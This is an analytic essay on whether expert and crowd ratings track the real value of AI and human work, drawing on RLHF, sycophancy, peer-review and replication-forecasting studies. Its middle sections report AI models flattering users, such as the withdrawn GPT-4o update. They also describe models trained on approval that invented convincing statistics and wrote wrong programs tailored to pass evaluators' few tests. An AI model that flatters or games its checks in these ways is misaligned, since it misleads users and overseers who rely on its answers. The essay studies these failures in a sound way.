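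Suppose half of all analysts are careful, and 80% of careful analysts but only 30% of careless ones write polished reports. A polished report then comes from a careful analyst 73% of the time. If AI tools let 95% of both groups write polished reports, that figure falls to 50%, so polish is no longer evidence that the analyst was careful.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for such a change in 2.1 million preprints (research papers posted online before formal publication). They used the wording of abstracts to estimate which papers had AI help. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its words and sentences, and checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

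Among papers without detected AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be, even though AI-assisted writing was more complex overall. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often hides weak research.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Publication and review scores are expert judgments, not measures of how useful a paper turned out to be. The AI-assisted papers with the most complex writing received worse scores, so the language can't have completely hidden their weaknesses. Reviewers may have noticed the weaknesses anyway, or they may have disliked a style they associated with AI. Authors with weaker papers may also have let AI rewrite more of the text. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge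 that their study can't establish causes and that their detection method is imperfect.

The result for papers without AI help may be compatible with that of Feld and colleagues, whose editors made papers simpler and raised their ratings. Complexity here refers to the length of words and sentences, not the quality of the writing. Difficult subjects may need technical terms, and researchers who work on them may produce stronger papers. Simplifying one of those papers could still improve its ratings.

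AI has also made writers harder to tell apart. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) found in *Bridging Language Barriers* that native and non-native English speakers' vocabulary ranges have become more similar. This is fairer to researchers who write in a second language, but it gives reviewers fewer clues about how much care went into a paper.

Readers can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements in which easy reading was associated with falsehood, and they began to judge easy statements as less likely to be true. The training required feedback about which statements were true. GDPval graders never find out how a deliverable fared in use, so they cannot learn this way when polish is misleading.

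### Why hiding the name doesn't hide the style

A blind comparison prevents graders from favouring a famous name, but writing style can still affect their choice. It can make the work easier or more pleasant to read, which can influence graders even if they don't know who wrote it. It can also reveal the author, as when a GDPval grader recognises one model's habits of punctuation.

AI writing leaves traces in word choice that remain after the names are removed. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang et al., 2025) used changes in word frequency to estimate that AI had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024. This method measures AI use across many papers and doesn't identify the author of any particular one, but a grader who has read hundreds of chatbot answers may notice some of the traces.

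Arena found a related problem in its own votes. Since March 2026, it has sometimes interrupted a user's conversation with one model to show answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), models from the same company as the original model had an advantage, which the ranking now corrects for. Users may have grown used to that company's style, or its models may have continued more smoothly from text like their own.

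Style also causes an error that more data won't remove. If one economics student hires an editor, only that student's paper gets a better rating, but an AI model's style is much the same on every task. If the model's work were exactly as useful as a professional's, and its style had the effect that editing had on the economists' papers, it would win about 56% of comparisons instead of 50%, however many comparisons were collected.

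## What happens when work is made to win ratings

Developers compare versions of an AI model by how often people prefer its answers, and they also train models directly on those preferences. Both practices shape the model's style. Ratings that are a fair guide to ordinary professional work can therefore become a poor guide to the model's work, even if the graders read just as carefully.

### The best-rated of a hundred reports

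Suppose a hundred analysts each write a report for the same client, and graders rate every report by a simple rule:

rating = value + polish

In this example, a report's value is how useful it will turn out to be, and its polish is presentation that doesn't make it more useful. The two are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Ratings then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 and correlate with value at 0.71, a much stronger link than researchers have found for grants or papers. The highest of a hundred draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating is about 3.5. Value and polish contribute equally to the ratings, so about half of that, 1.8, is value. The client would have got 2.5 by choosing on value itself, but a report with a value of 1.8 is still excellent.

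Now suppose new software makes polish easy to vary, so that its standard deviation rises to 3. The analysts are no worse at analysis, and the graders use the same rule.

| | Polish varies little (1) | Polish varies a lot (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rating and value | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Rating of the best-rated report | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Polish of that report | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| Value of that report | 1.8 | 0.8 |

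Value now accounts for only a tenth of the variation in ratings. The best report's value has fallen by more than half, but someone who saw only the ratings would think it had become more than twice as good.

The top-rated report is still better than an average one. Selection does harm only if more polished reports tend to be less valuable, as when an analyst makes a report more impressive by leaving out the caveats. If polish and value had a correlation of −0.5 in the second case, the top-rated report would be about 0.5 standard deviations less valuable than average.

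A measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Training a model on ratings can worsen this problem more than using ratings to select finished work. A client can only choose among reports that analysts happened to write, while training repeatedly shifts everything a model writes towards whatever scored well.

### How a model learns from approval

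RLHF starts with a model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. The developer then takes three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people mark which one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
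3. The main model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, developers usually maximise the average of

*r* − β × log(*p*new / *p*old),

where *p*new is the probability that the model now gives to an answer and *p*old is the probability it gave before this training. The second term penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour. A small β lets it go a long way in search of a higher score.

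*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what the developer wants, such as correct answers, from what human raters approve and from what the reward model predicts they will approve. If a model exploits a mistake that only the reward model makes, people will notice the bad answers and reject them. But if the raters make the same mistake, approval will go up, and the developer may think the model has improved.

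For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid the problem by having software check the answers. But reliable checks are difficult or impossible to write for many other tasks, such as customer service and teaching (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*).

### Does human feedback teach flattery?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell its judges what they want to hear, can raise an answer's rating without improving the answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had used for training. Crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled how the answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs,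 and the researchers used a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels.

The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested how well people resist a persuasive falsehood. For each of 266 misconceptions, crowdworkers compared an answer that corrected the user with one that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answer persuasive, the researchers picked the one that a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. On the hardest ones, the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored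 the falsehood above the correction 45% of the time.

Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic was training Claude 2 with that reward model. But when the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two forms became less common.

Research from 2026 suggests human preferences are a smaller part of the cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They had an AI grader judge how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its verdicts matched people's in about 92% of test cases.

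| Source of preferences | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made mistaken moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So whether ratings reward flattery depends a good deal on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

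In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training raised it in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was close to zero.

Human approval could still be partly responsible. Before preference training, a model imitates example answers, which developers sometimes take from existing models. If those models had learned from ratings to flatter users, the new model could pick up the habit from their answers.

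AI judges can also teach a model to agree too readily. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. They trained a small model on the scores of judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values picked at random had no consistent effect.

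### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

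The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI published no experiment showing how much the user ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. However, some of its expert testers, who spend long sessions with each new model, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results. It released the model, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

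The experts' impressions were a better guide than the users' ratings, but this is weak evidence about experts in general. These testers didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone. OpenAI also doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

### Sycophancy in current models

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compared 17 models and found that the share of topics on which a model gave up its position ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. Among the 12 models with Arena scores, which are based on votes, those with higher scores tended to be less sycophantic.

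Newer models aren't consistently less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more reasons for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reported that sycophancy in Google's Gemini rose from version 2.0 to 2.5, then fell back to about its original level in 3.0.

The results also depend heavily on the test. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models for verdicts on moral dilemmas, then had a simulated user push back by either stating the opposite opinion or only questioning the answer. To account for verdicts that change at random, they also asked for a second verdict with no pushback.

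GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opposing opinion than after no pushback, but only 5 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points after the opinion and 22 after the challenge. Claude Opus 5 didn't give way to either. When ten of the models were ranked by how much each kind of pressure affected them, the two rankings were essentially unrelated. Huang and Zhang didn't score verdicts on these dilemmas as right or wrong, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

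Simple tests can miss the problem. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models scored zero on such tests in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompt and question type. But one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the user's one-sided account of a quarrel half the time in a different test of only ten prompts.

### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

A blind grader is less exposed to flattery than a user because the work isn't addressed to the grader. But a model could still win a blind grader's approval by making its errors harder to see, a possibility Wen and colleagues tested.

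In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after approval training.

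| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

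Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In the first reading experiment, evaluators judging the trained model did worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. They put in as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's work in the programming task.

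The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In one case, a model made up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read, so students relied more on running tests. They usually wrote only three to five, and the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of these while failing most of the full set. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full tests but failed the first one a student tried, while the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full tests but all of the student's.

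### A dispute over the experiment

It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task was never given the passage. The main model was given a version so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Because the main model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could teach the main model little except how to sound convincing.

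Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment that used Chatbot Arena preferences, this time with full passages and a newer model. Approval training now raised accuracy from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because human raters often have limited information too.

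The new experiment had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more persuasive. It also covered only one of the three settings. The programming model had full information more often, although its training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The training also limited the length of its programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that confused the students.

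The original evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but it is unclear how often normal training would produce such answers. The two sets of results suggest that this depends on what the judge can check. If the judge has enough information to recognise a correct answer, training for approval can make a model much more accurate. This matches the case in the earlier example where most of the variation in ratings comes from value.

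### Showing raters what happens next

Some ratings are hard to get right because the rater has to predict how a user will fare. A model can then raise its ratings by making the rater too optimistic. Kim and colleagues argue that people judge even half-finished reasoning by where they expect it to lead. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the guesswork by simulating a consequence before asking for the rating.

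The main test was an online shop. A chatbot could see each product's features and price, while the customer had to ask about them. Under ordinary RLHF, the customer asked questions, made a decision and rated the chatbot. With the new method, the customer gave the rating only after a second AI model had simulated what happened next, for instance that the customer bought a television and found that it lacked the required 8K resolution. A large language model played the customer during training, so neither version used human ratings.

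Liang and colleagues scored each customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. They then had 200 people each use one of the two chatbots and rate it. Participants rated the chatbot again after learning whether their purchase had the required feature, and buyers could then return the product.

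| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Yet its first ratings were almost the same as the other chatbot's, so anyone relying on them would have thought the two equally good. For that chatbot, first ratings had no detectable link with how well customers did, but for the other they did have one, even though the same kind of people answered the same question about both.

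The simulator is the method's weak point. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes do limited damage because it isn't given what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading it. When they replaced the simulator with a much smaller model, customers in simulated tests still did better than with immediate ratings, scoring 0.12 instead of −0.71. With the larger simulator, they scored 0.18.

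This argument covers lies, but not consistent errors in the simulator. If a simulator wrongly predicted that the most expensive television always lasts longest, a chatbot could earn high ratings by honestly recommending it. In the shop, the important outcome can be looked up in a table, but no such table exists for whether a merger analysis will prove correct or a care plan will work. The researchers say that complicated, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

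### Experts with time and reference files

GDPval's graders should be harder to mislead than any of the evaluators in these experiments, because they have expertise, reference files and time. Expertise would have been little use for a question about an unfamiliar passage, but more time might well have helped, since the answer key for the reading task came from people who had no time limit.

Raters can pick better work even if they only partly resist the influence of polish. If careful reading halved the effect of polish on ratings, the best-rated report in the earlier example would have a value of 1.4 instead of 0.8. Reducing the effect to a third of its size would return the value to 1.8, where it was before polish became easy to produce.

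But a model trained on experts' ratings can adapt to the way experts check work. The programming students had relevant skills and could run the code, but training still produced wrong programs that passed the kinds of tests they usually wrote. Lawyers and accountants also have checking habits. If they usually verify the totals in a spreadsheet but not the assumptions behind them, training a model on their approval rewards correct totals more than sound assumptions.

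Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different skill, and they say more capable ones might produce different results. Sharma and colleagues studied crowdworkers, and Liang and colleagues recruited members of the public. Si and colleagues did use experts, who overrated AI research proposals by nearly two points, but their study can't show whether training on approval made the proposals more appealing. These studies give good reason to expect that training on approval can make ratings less reliable, but they don't estimate how large this effect is for experts who have time to check the work.

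The risk to GDPval also depends on how developers use it, and is lower if they only measure finished models with it than if they train models against it. GDPval's automated grader works like a reward model, so training a model to score well on it would optimise for experts' preferences, including their blind spots, and for the grader's mistakes.

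## Which later outcome should count?

Most of the correlations between expert ratings and later outcomes are below 0.3. That may be because experts judge quality badly, but citations, sales and code changes may also measure it badly. Researchers can estimate how much random noise in an outcome weakens the correlation, but more data won't correct an outcome that consistently reflects things other than quality.

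### The criterion problem

Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, have worked on this difficulty for about a century. They use the word "criterion" for the outcome that a selection test should predict. The *criterion problem* is that researchers can rarely measure the outcome an employer cares about, such as being a good doctor, so they settle for something more convenient. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) quotes the psychologist Rains Wallace, who complained that his colleagues concentrated on criteria "that are predictable rather than appropriate".

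The best-known example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their test scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 24% of those in the highest. But the military needed pilots who would do well in combat. To measure that, the Navy asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name men they would gladly fly alongside and men they wouldn't. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree. The Army got the same result with its own combat measures.

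The tests may have been better than this suggests. Most weak candidates had failed training and never reached combat, so the range of scores among those who did was narrow. The nominations may also partly reflect popularity. Still, the tests' success in predicting training results gave the military little assurance that they could predict performance in combat.

An outcome measure can leave out something important, which psychologists call deficiency, or include something irrelevant, which they call contamination (SIOP, *Criterion Theory and Development*, 2024). Citations have both faults. A doctor who changes a treatment after reading a paper usually doesn't cite it, and a famous author's paper gets some citations because of the author's fame rather than its content. Deficiency tends to make ratings look worse at predicting value than they are, but contamination can make them look better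 if it also affects the raters, as an author's fame does.

A later rating from another expert doesn't solve the problem, because raters don't fully agree with each other. Personnel researchers mostly use supervisors' ratings as their outcome, and *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts the agreement between raters at 0.68 for nonmanagerial jobs. By the attenuation formula, even a perfect test would then correlate with one supervisor's rating at no more than about 0.82. Gottfredson (1991) points out in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* that there is generally no ultimate criterion against which to check the others. SIOP, the professional body for industrial and organizational psychologists, therefore suggests using several outcomes.

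### When acceptance causes success

Suppose a supervisor learns that an employee got the top score on a reasoning test, and then rates that employee's decisions highly. The test will seem to predict good decisions even if the supervisor gave the high rating because of the score. Similarly, *Rethinking neuropsychological test validity in dementia assessment* warns that doctors often use cognitive tests to diagnose dementia, so a test can appear accurate because it helped determine the diagnosis.

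Reviewers' scores can influence citations in the same way, because accepted papers get more readers. Suppose a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, but the scores are random draws from a bell curve. If acceptance raises citations by half a standard deviation, scores will correlate with citations at about 0.16. If it raises them by a full standard deviation, the correlation will be about 0.29.

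In this example, scores would not correlate with citations among the rejected papers. Among papers rejected from NeurIPS and ICLR, scores did correlate with citations, so the effect of acceptance on citations can't explain the whole correlation.

Fame doesn't seem to fully explain citations either. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citations to judge which research will have more impact. Its advantage remained when the researchers compared papers with similar authors, institutions, topics and dates. Something else about a paper must help predict its citations, though it may not be the paper's quality.

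### Recognition that comes late

Some papers take years to find their readers, and a short follow-up will count them as failures. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied this with 661,643 research articles from 2001. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper, going back to 1980, had cited together. A paper's novelty is the sum over its new pairs of

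1 − similarity of the two journals,

where two journals are similar if other papers cite them alongside the same third journals. A paper that cites a materials journal and a neuroscience journal together for the first time scores higher than one that joins two branches of chemistry. About 89% of papers had no new pairs. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

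Over 15 years, the odds of being among the most-cited 1% were 57% higher for highly novel papers than for comparable papers with no new pairs. But when the researchers counted only the first year or two of citations, highly novel papers were less likely to be in that group. They gained a clear advantage only from the fourth year, and moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain one.

The extra recognition came from other fields. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no clear advantage within their own. They also appeared in journals with impact factors (the average number of recent citations per article) about 17% lower than expected. Novel papers in leading journals also gained recognition late, so publication in less prominent journals didn't fully explain the delay.

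The measure is imperfect because a new pair of references isn't necessarily a new idea. The main analysis also counted a pair only if another paper reused it within three years, which leaves out ideas that nobody picked up quickly. The 57% increase in odds raises a paper's chance of reaching the top 1% from about 1.0% to 1.6%, but highly novel papers were also more likely to be among the least cited.

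Late recognition can't explain why ratings and citations correlate so weakly overall, because highly novel papers are only about 1% of the total. For most papers, early citations predict later ones well. The delay matters much more to a funder looking for rare breakthroughs, since a reviewer who correctly backs an unusual project may seem wrong for years.

A short follow-up can also make reviewers' scores look better at predicting later value than they are. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Boudreau and others in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. If early readers also neglect novel work, scores and early citations will agree partly because both are too low for that work.

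### Judging a decision by its result

A good plan can fail because someone carried it out badly or was unlucky. With enough cases, luck averages out, but people tend to draw conclusions from a single result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it.

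Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the risk in both versions, and the doctor couldn't have known the result. Students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of 140 such pairs of ratings, higher after a failure in 9%, and the same in 46%. The experiment may understate the bias, because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answers. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that results affected the ratings.

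An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision maker knew. For example, if a patient dies, the doctor may have overlooked a warning sign. Baron and Hershey ruled out this use of outcomes by giving students all the relevant information.

Outcome bias is a problem for any follow-up that relies on later opinions. A client's opinion of a legal brief, for example, may depend on whether the client won in court. In Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, reviewers who saw the experimental results were right to use them when rating how well a method worked, but those results are a less reliable guide to whether the idea was worth trying.

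### Forecasting whether findings replicate

A replication avoids several of these faults. Researchers repeat a published experiment with new and usually more participants, and check whether the original effect appears. The result comes within months or years, and the original journal's prestige has little influence on it. In several projects, other researchers forecast the results.

Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled forecasts for 103 findings from four projects. Forecasters estimated each finding's chance of replicating in a survey. They then traded contracts that paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 0.70 roughly means traders put the chance at 70%. Colin Camerer and colleagues ran two of the four projects, one on economics experiments and one on social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*.

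| Findings | Number | Share that replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, first project | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Psychology, Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Nature and Science | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

Across all 103 findings, market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the replication results, and survey averages had a correlation of 0.56. Both correlations are much stronger than those between reviewers' scores and citations. But the economics forecasters were right no more often than someone who predicted that every finding would replicate.

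Forecasters were also too optimistic, with an average market price of 0.63 when only 49% of findings replicated. They were right more often when they expected a finding to fail. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, only three replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed. Their optimism could explain this difference, because optimistic forecasters give a finding less than an even chance only when they doubt it strongly. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that experts can reject weak work but can't rank good work. Some of the failures may also have been false negatives, because two of the projects had limited power to detect small effects.

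Later studies found similar accuracy. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The team then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two others chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12, and prices correlated with results at 0.51. Testing mostly experiments with extreme prices raises the correlation, the reverse of range restriction. If prices follow a bell curve, the correlation for all 41 experiments would be about 0.43.

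### How much of this is expertise?

Much of the forecasters' success could come from the original papers' p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. A rule using only this cut-off would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. The rule's correlation with the results was 0.46, lower than the markets', so the markets may have added some information about how likely each finding was to replicate.

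People's forecasts again added little to p-values in a study of COVID-19 preprints. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that a market's starting prices, based only on p-values, classified 76% of results correctly. After people had traded, the final prices classified 69% correctly, and the survey averages classified 72% correctly.

*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that researchers could predict the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses in a US defence research programme, where they had no original p-values to read. But a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about a third of the time, even at the usual 5% significance threshold.

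The replication studies also had far more raters than a journal or funder does. The pooled surveys collected about 72 forecasts per finding. If each forecaster were as reliable as one of the Austrian Science Fund's reviewers, using only three forecasters would reduce the surveys' correlation from 0.56 to about 0.41.

That is still higher than most of the figures for grants and papers. Experts therefore seem to predict better when asked about a specific event than when asked to score general quality. But none of these studies asked the same experts both kinds of question about the same work, so the advantage could also come from the p-values or from a less noisy outcome.

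Replication is also an incomplete measure of value, because a trivial finding can replicate perfectly. A successful replication doesn't guarantee that the original estimate was accurate, either. In Holzmeister and colleagues' study, the effects in the 14 successful replications averaged about 70% of their original size.

### What a research community later chose to do

Research ideas have no equivalent of a replication until someone carries them out. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead compare ideas with research published later. They gave AI agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of the agents' proposals with 11,566 papers from 2026.

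The benchmark measures how closely the proposals match those papers in citations and ideas. For ideas, an AI judge compares parts such as the problem, approach and research plan, and rarer matches count for more. The human level is how closely the 2026 papers match one another. On average, the agents reached 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas. They often chose the same problems as human researchers but seldom the same approaches.

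Zhong and colleagues caution that this measures agreement with a community's choices, not scientific merit. Matching a weak paper counts as much as matching a strong one, and a proposal that matches nothing might be a good idea that nobody has tried. Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave it the lowest ratings.

Those ratings came from a blind review of 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers. On a scale from 0 to 100, reviewers gave the AI proposals 50 for expected success and the papers 71, but the gap in presentation was only 4 points. AI proposals that matched no human paper scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those that matched one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

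Nobody carried out the proposals, however, so this conclusion depends on expert forecasts, which a later outcome is supposed to test. The comparison with human papers was also hardly blind, because reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated. They read each document's abstract too, and published abstracts often report that the method worked, so the human papers' higher scores for expected success may partly reflect results the reviewers had already seen.

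### A legal memo, a spreadsheet and a research plan

Checking a legal memo's specific claims would be a fairer test of the memo than whether the client wins. A checker could ask whether the cited cases support the memo's points, whether the other side raised an argument the writer missed, and whether the court accepted the arguments the writer called strong. The checker shouldn't know how reviewers rated the memo, and should judge the advice only on what the writer could have known.

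One memo would still be weak evidence of a lawyer's skill at prediction. Suppose one lawyer's predictions are right 80% of the time and another's 70%. If each makes a single prediction, the better lawyer comes out ahead 24% of the time, the weaker one comes out ahead 14% of the time, and they tie the other 62%. After 100 predictions each, the better lawyer is ahead about 94% of the time.

A spreadsheet is easier to test because people can use it under controlled conditions. For a sales forecast, a company could give the file to several employees who hadn't seen it and ask them to change a price, add a month and find the new total. It would record how many got the right answers and how long they took. Repeating the test a year later with new data would show whether the file was easy to maintain. Actual sales would be a worse measure, since a competitor's price cut can ruin a sound forecast.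 The National Research Council describes a similar method for judging workers, the job-sample test, in which they perform part of the actual job. Psychologists have long thought it the most convincing measure of performance, but it is usually expensive.

Someone has to carry out a research plan before its later value can be measured. A fair test would include plans that reviewers disliked, assign plans to researchers at random, and define success before the work begins. It would count a clear negative answer to an important question as a success. Giving each plan to two teams would help separate a bad plan from bad execution. At about 100 hours per project, as in Si and colleagues' study, testing 100 plans with two teams each would take about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person.

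## Grading AI work so that the grade says something about later value

Carrying out 100 research plans twice is far too expensive for someone who only wants to know which of two AI models does better work. A cheaper option is to keep asking experts which work they prefer, but take more care over how they reach their answers.

### Discussion before the final score

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a model resists known attacks in tests but new kinds of attack succeed once people are using it.

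Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the three proposals for each question. They scored the proposals alone, discussed disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and said how confident they were. They had about six minutes to score each proposal and four more to discuss it.

Baig and colleagues then checked each researcher's preferences against those of the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. This avoids the problem with the NIH panels, whose members agreed with one another after talking but not with other panels.

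| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement. It may have helped researchers who felt strongly confident, but the rise from 59% to 68% is based on about 70 comparisons at each stage and could be due to chance. The 83% comes from fewer than 20 comparisons.

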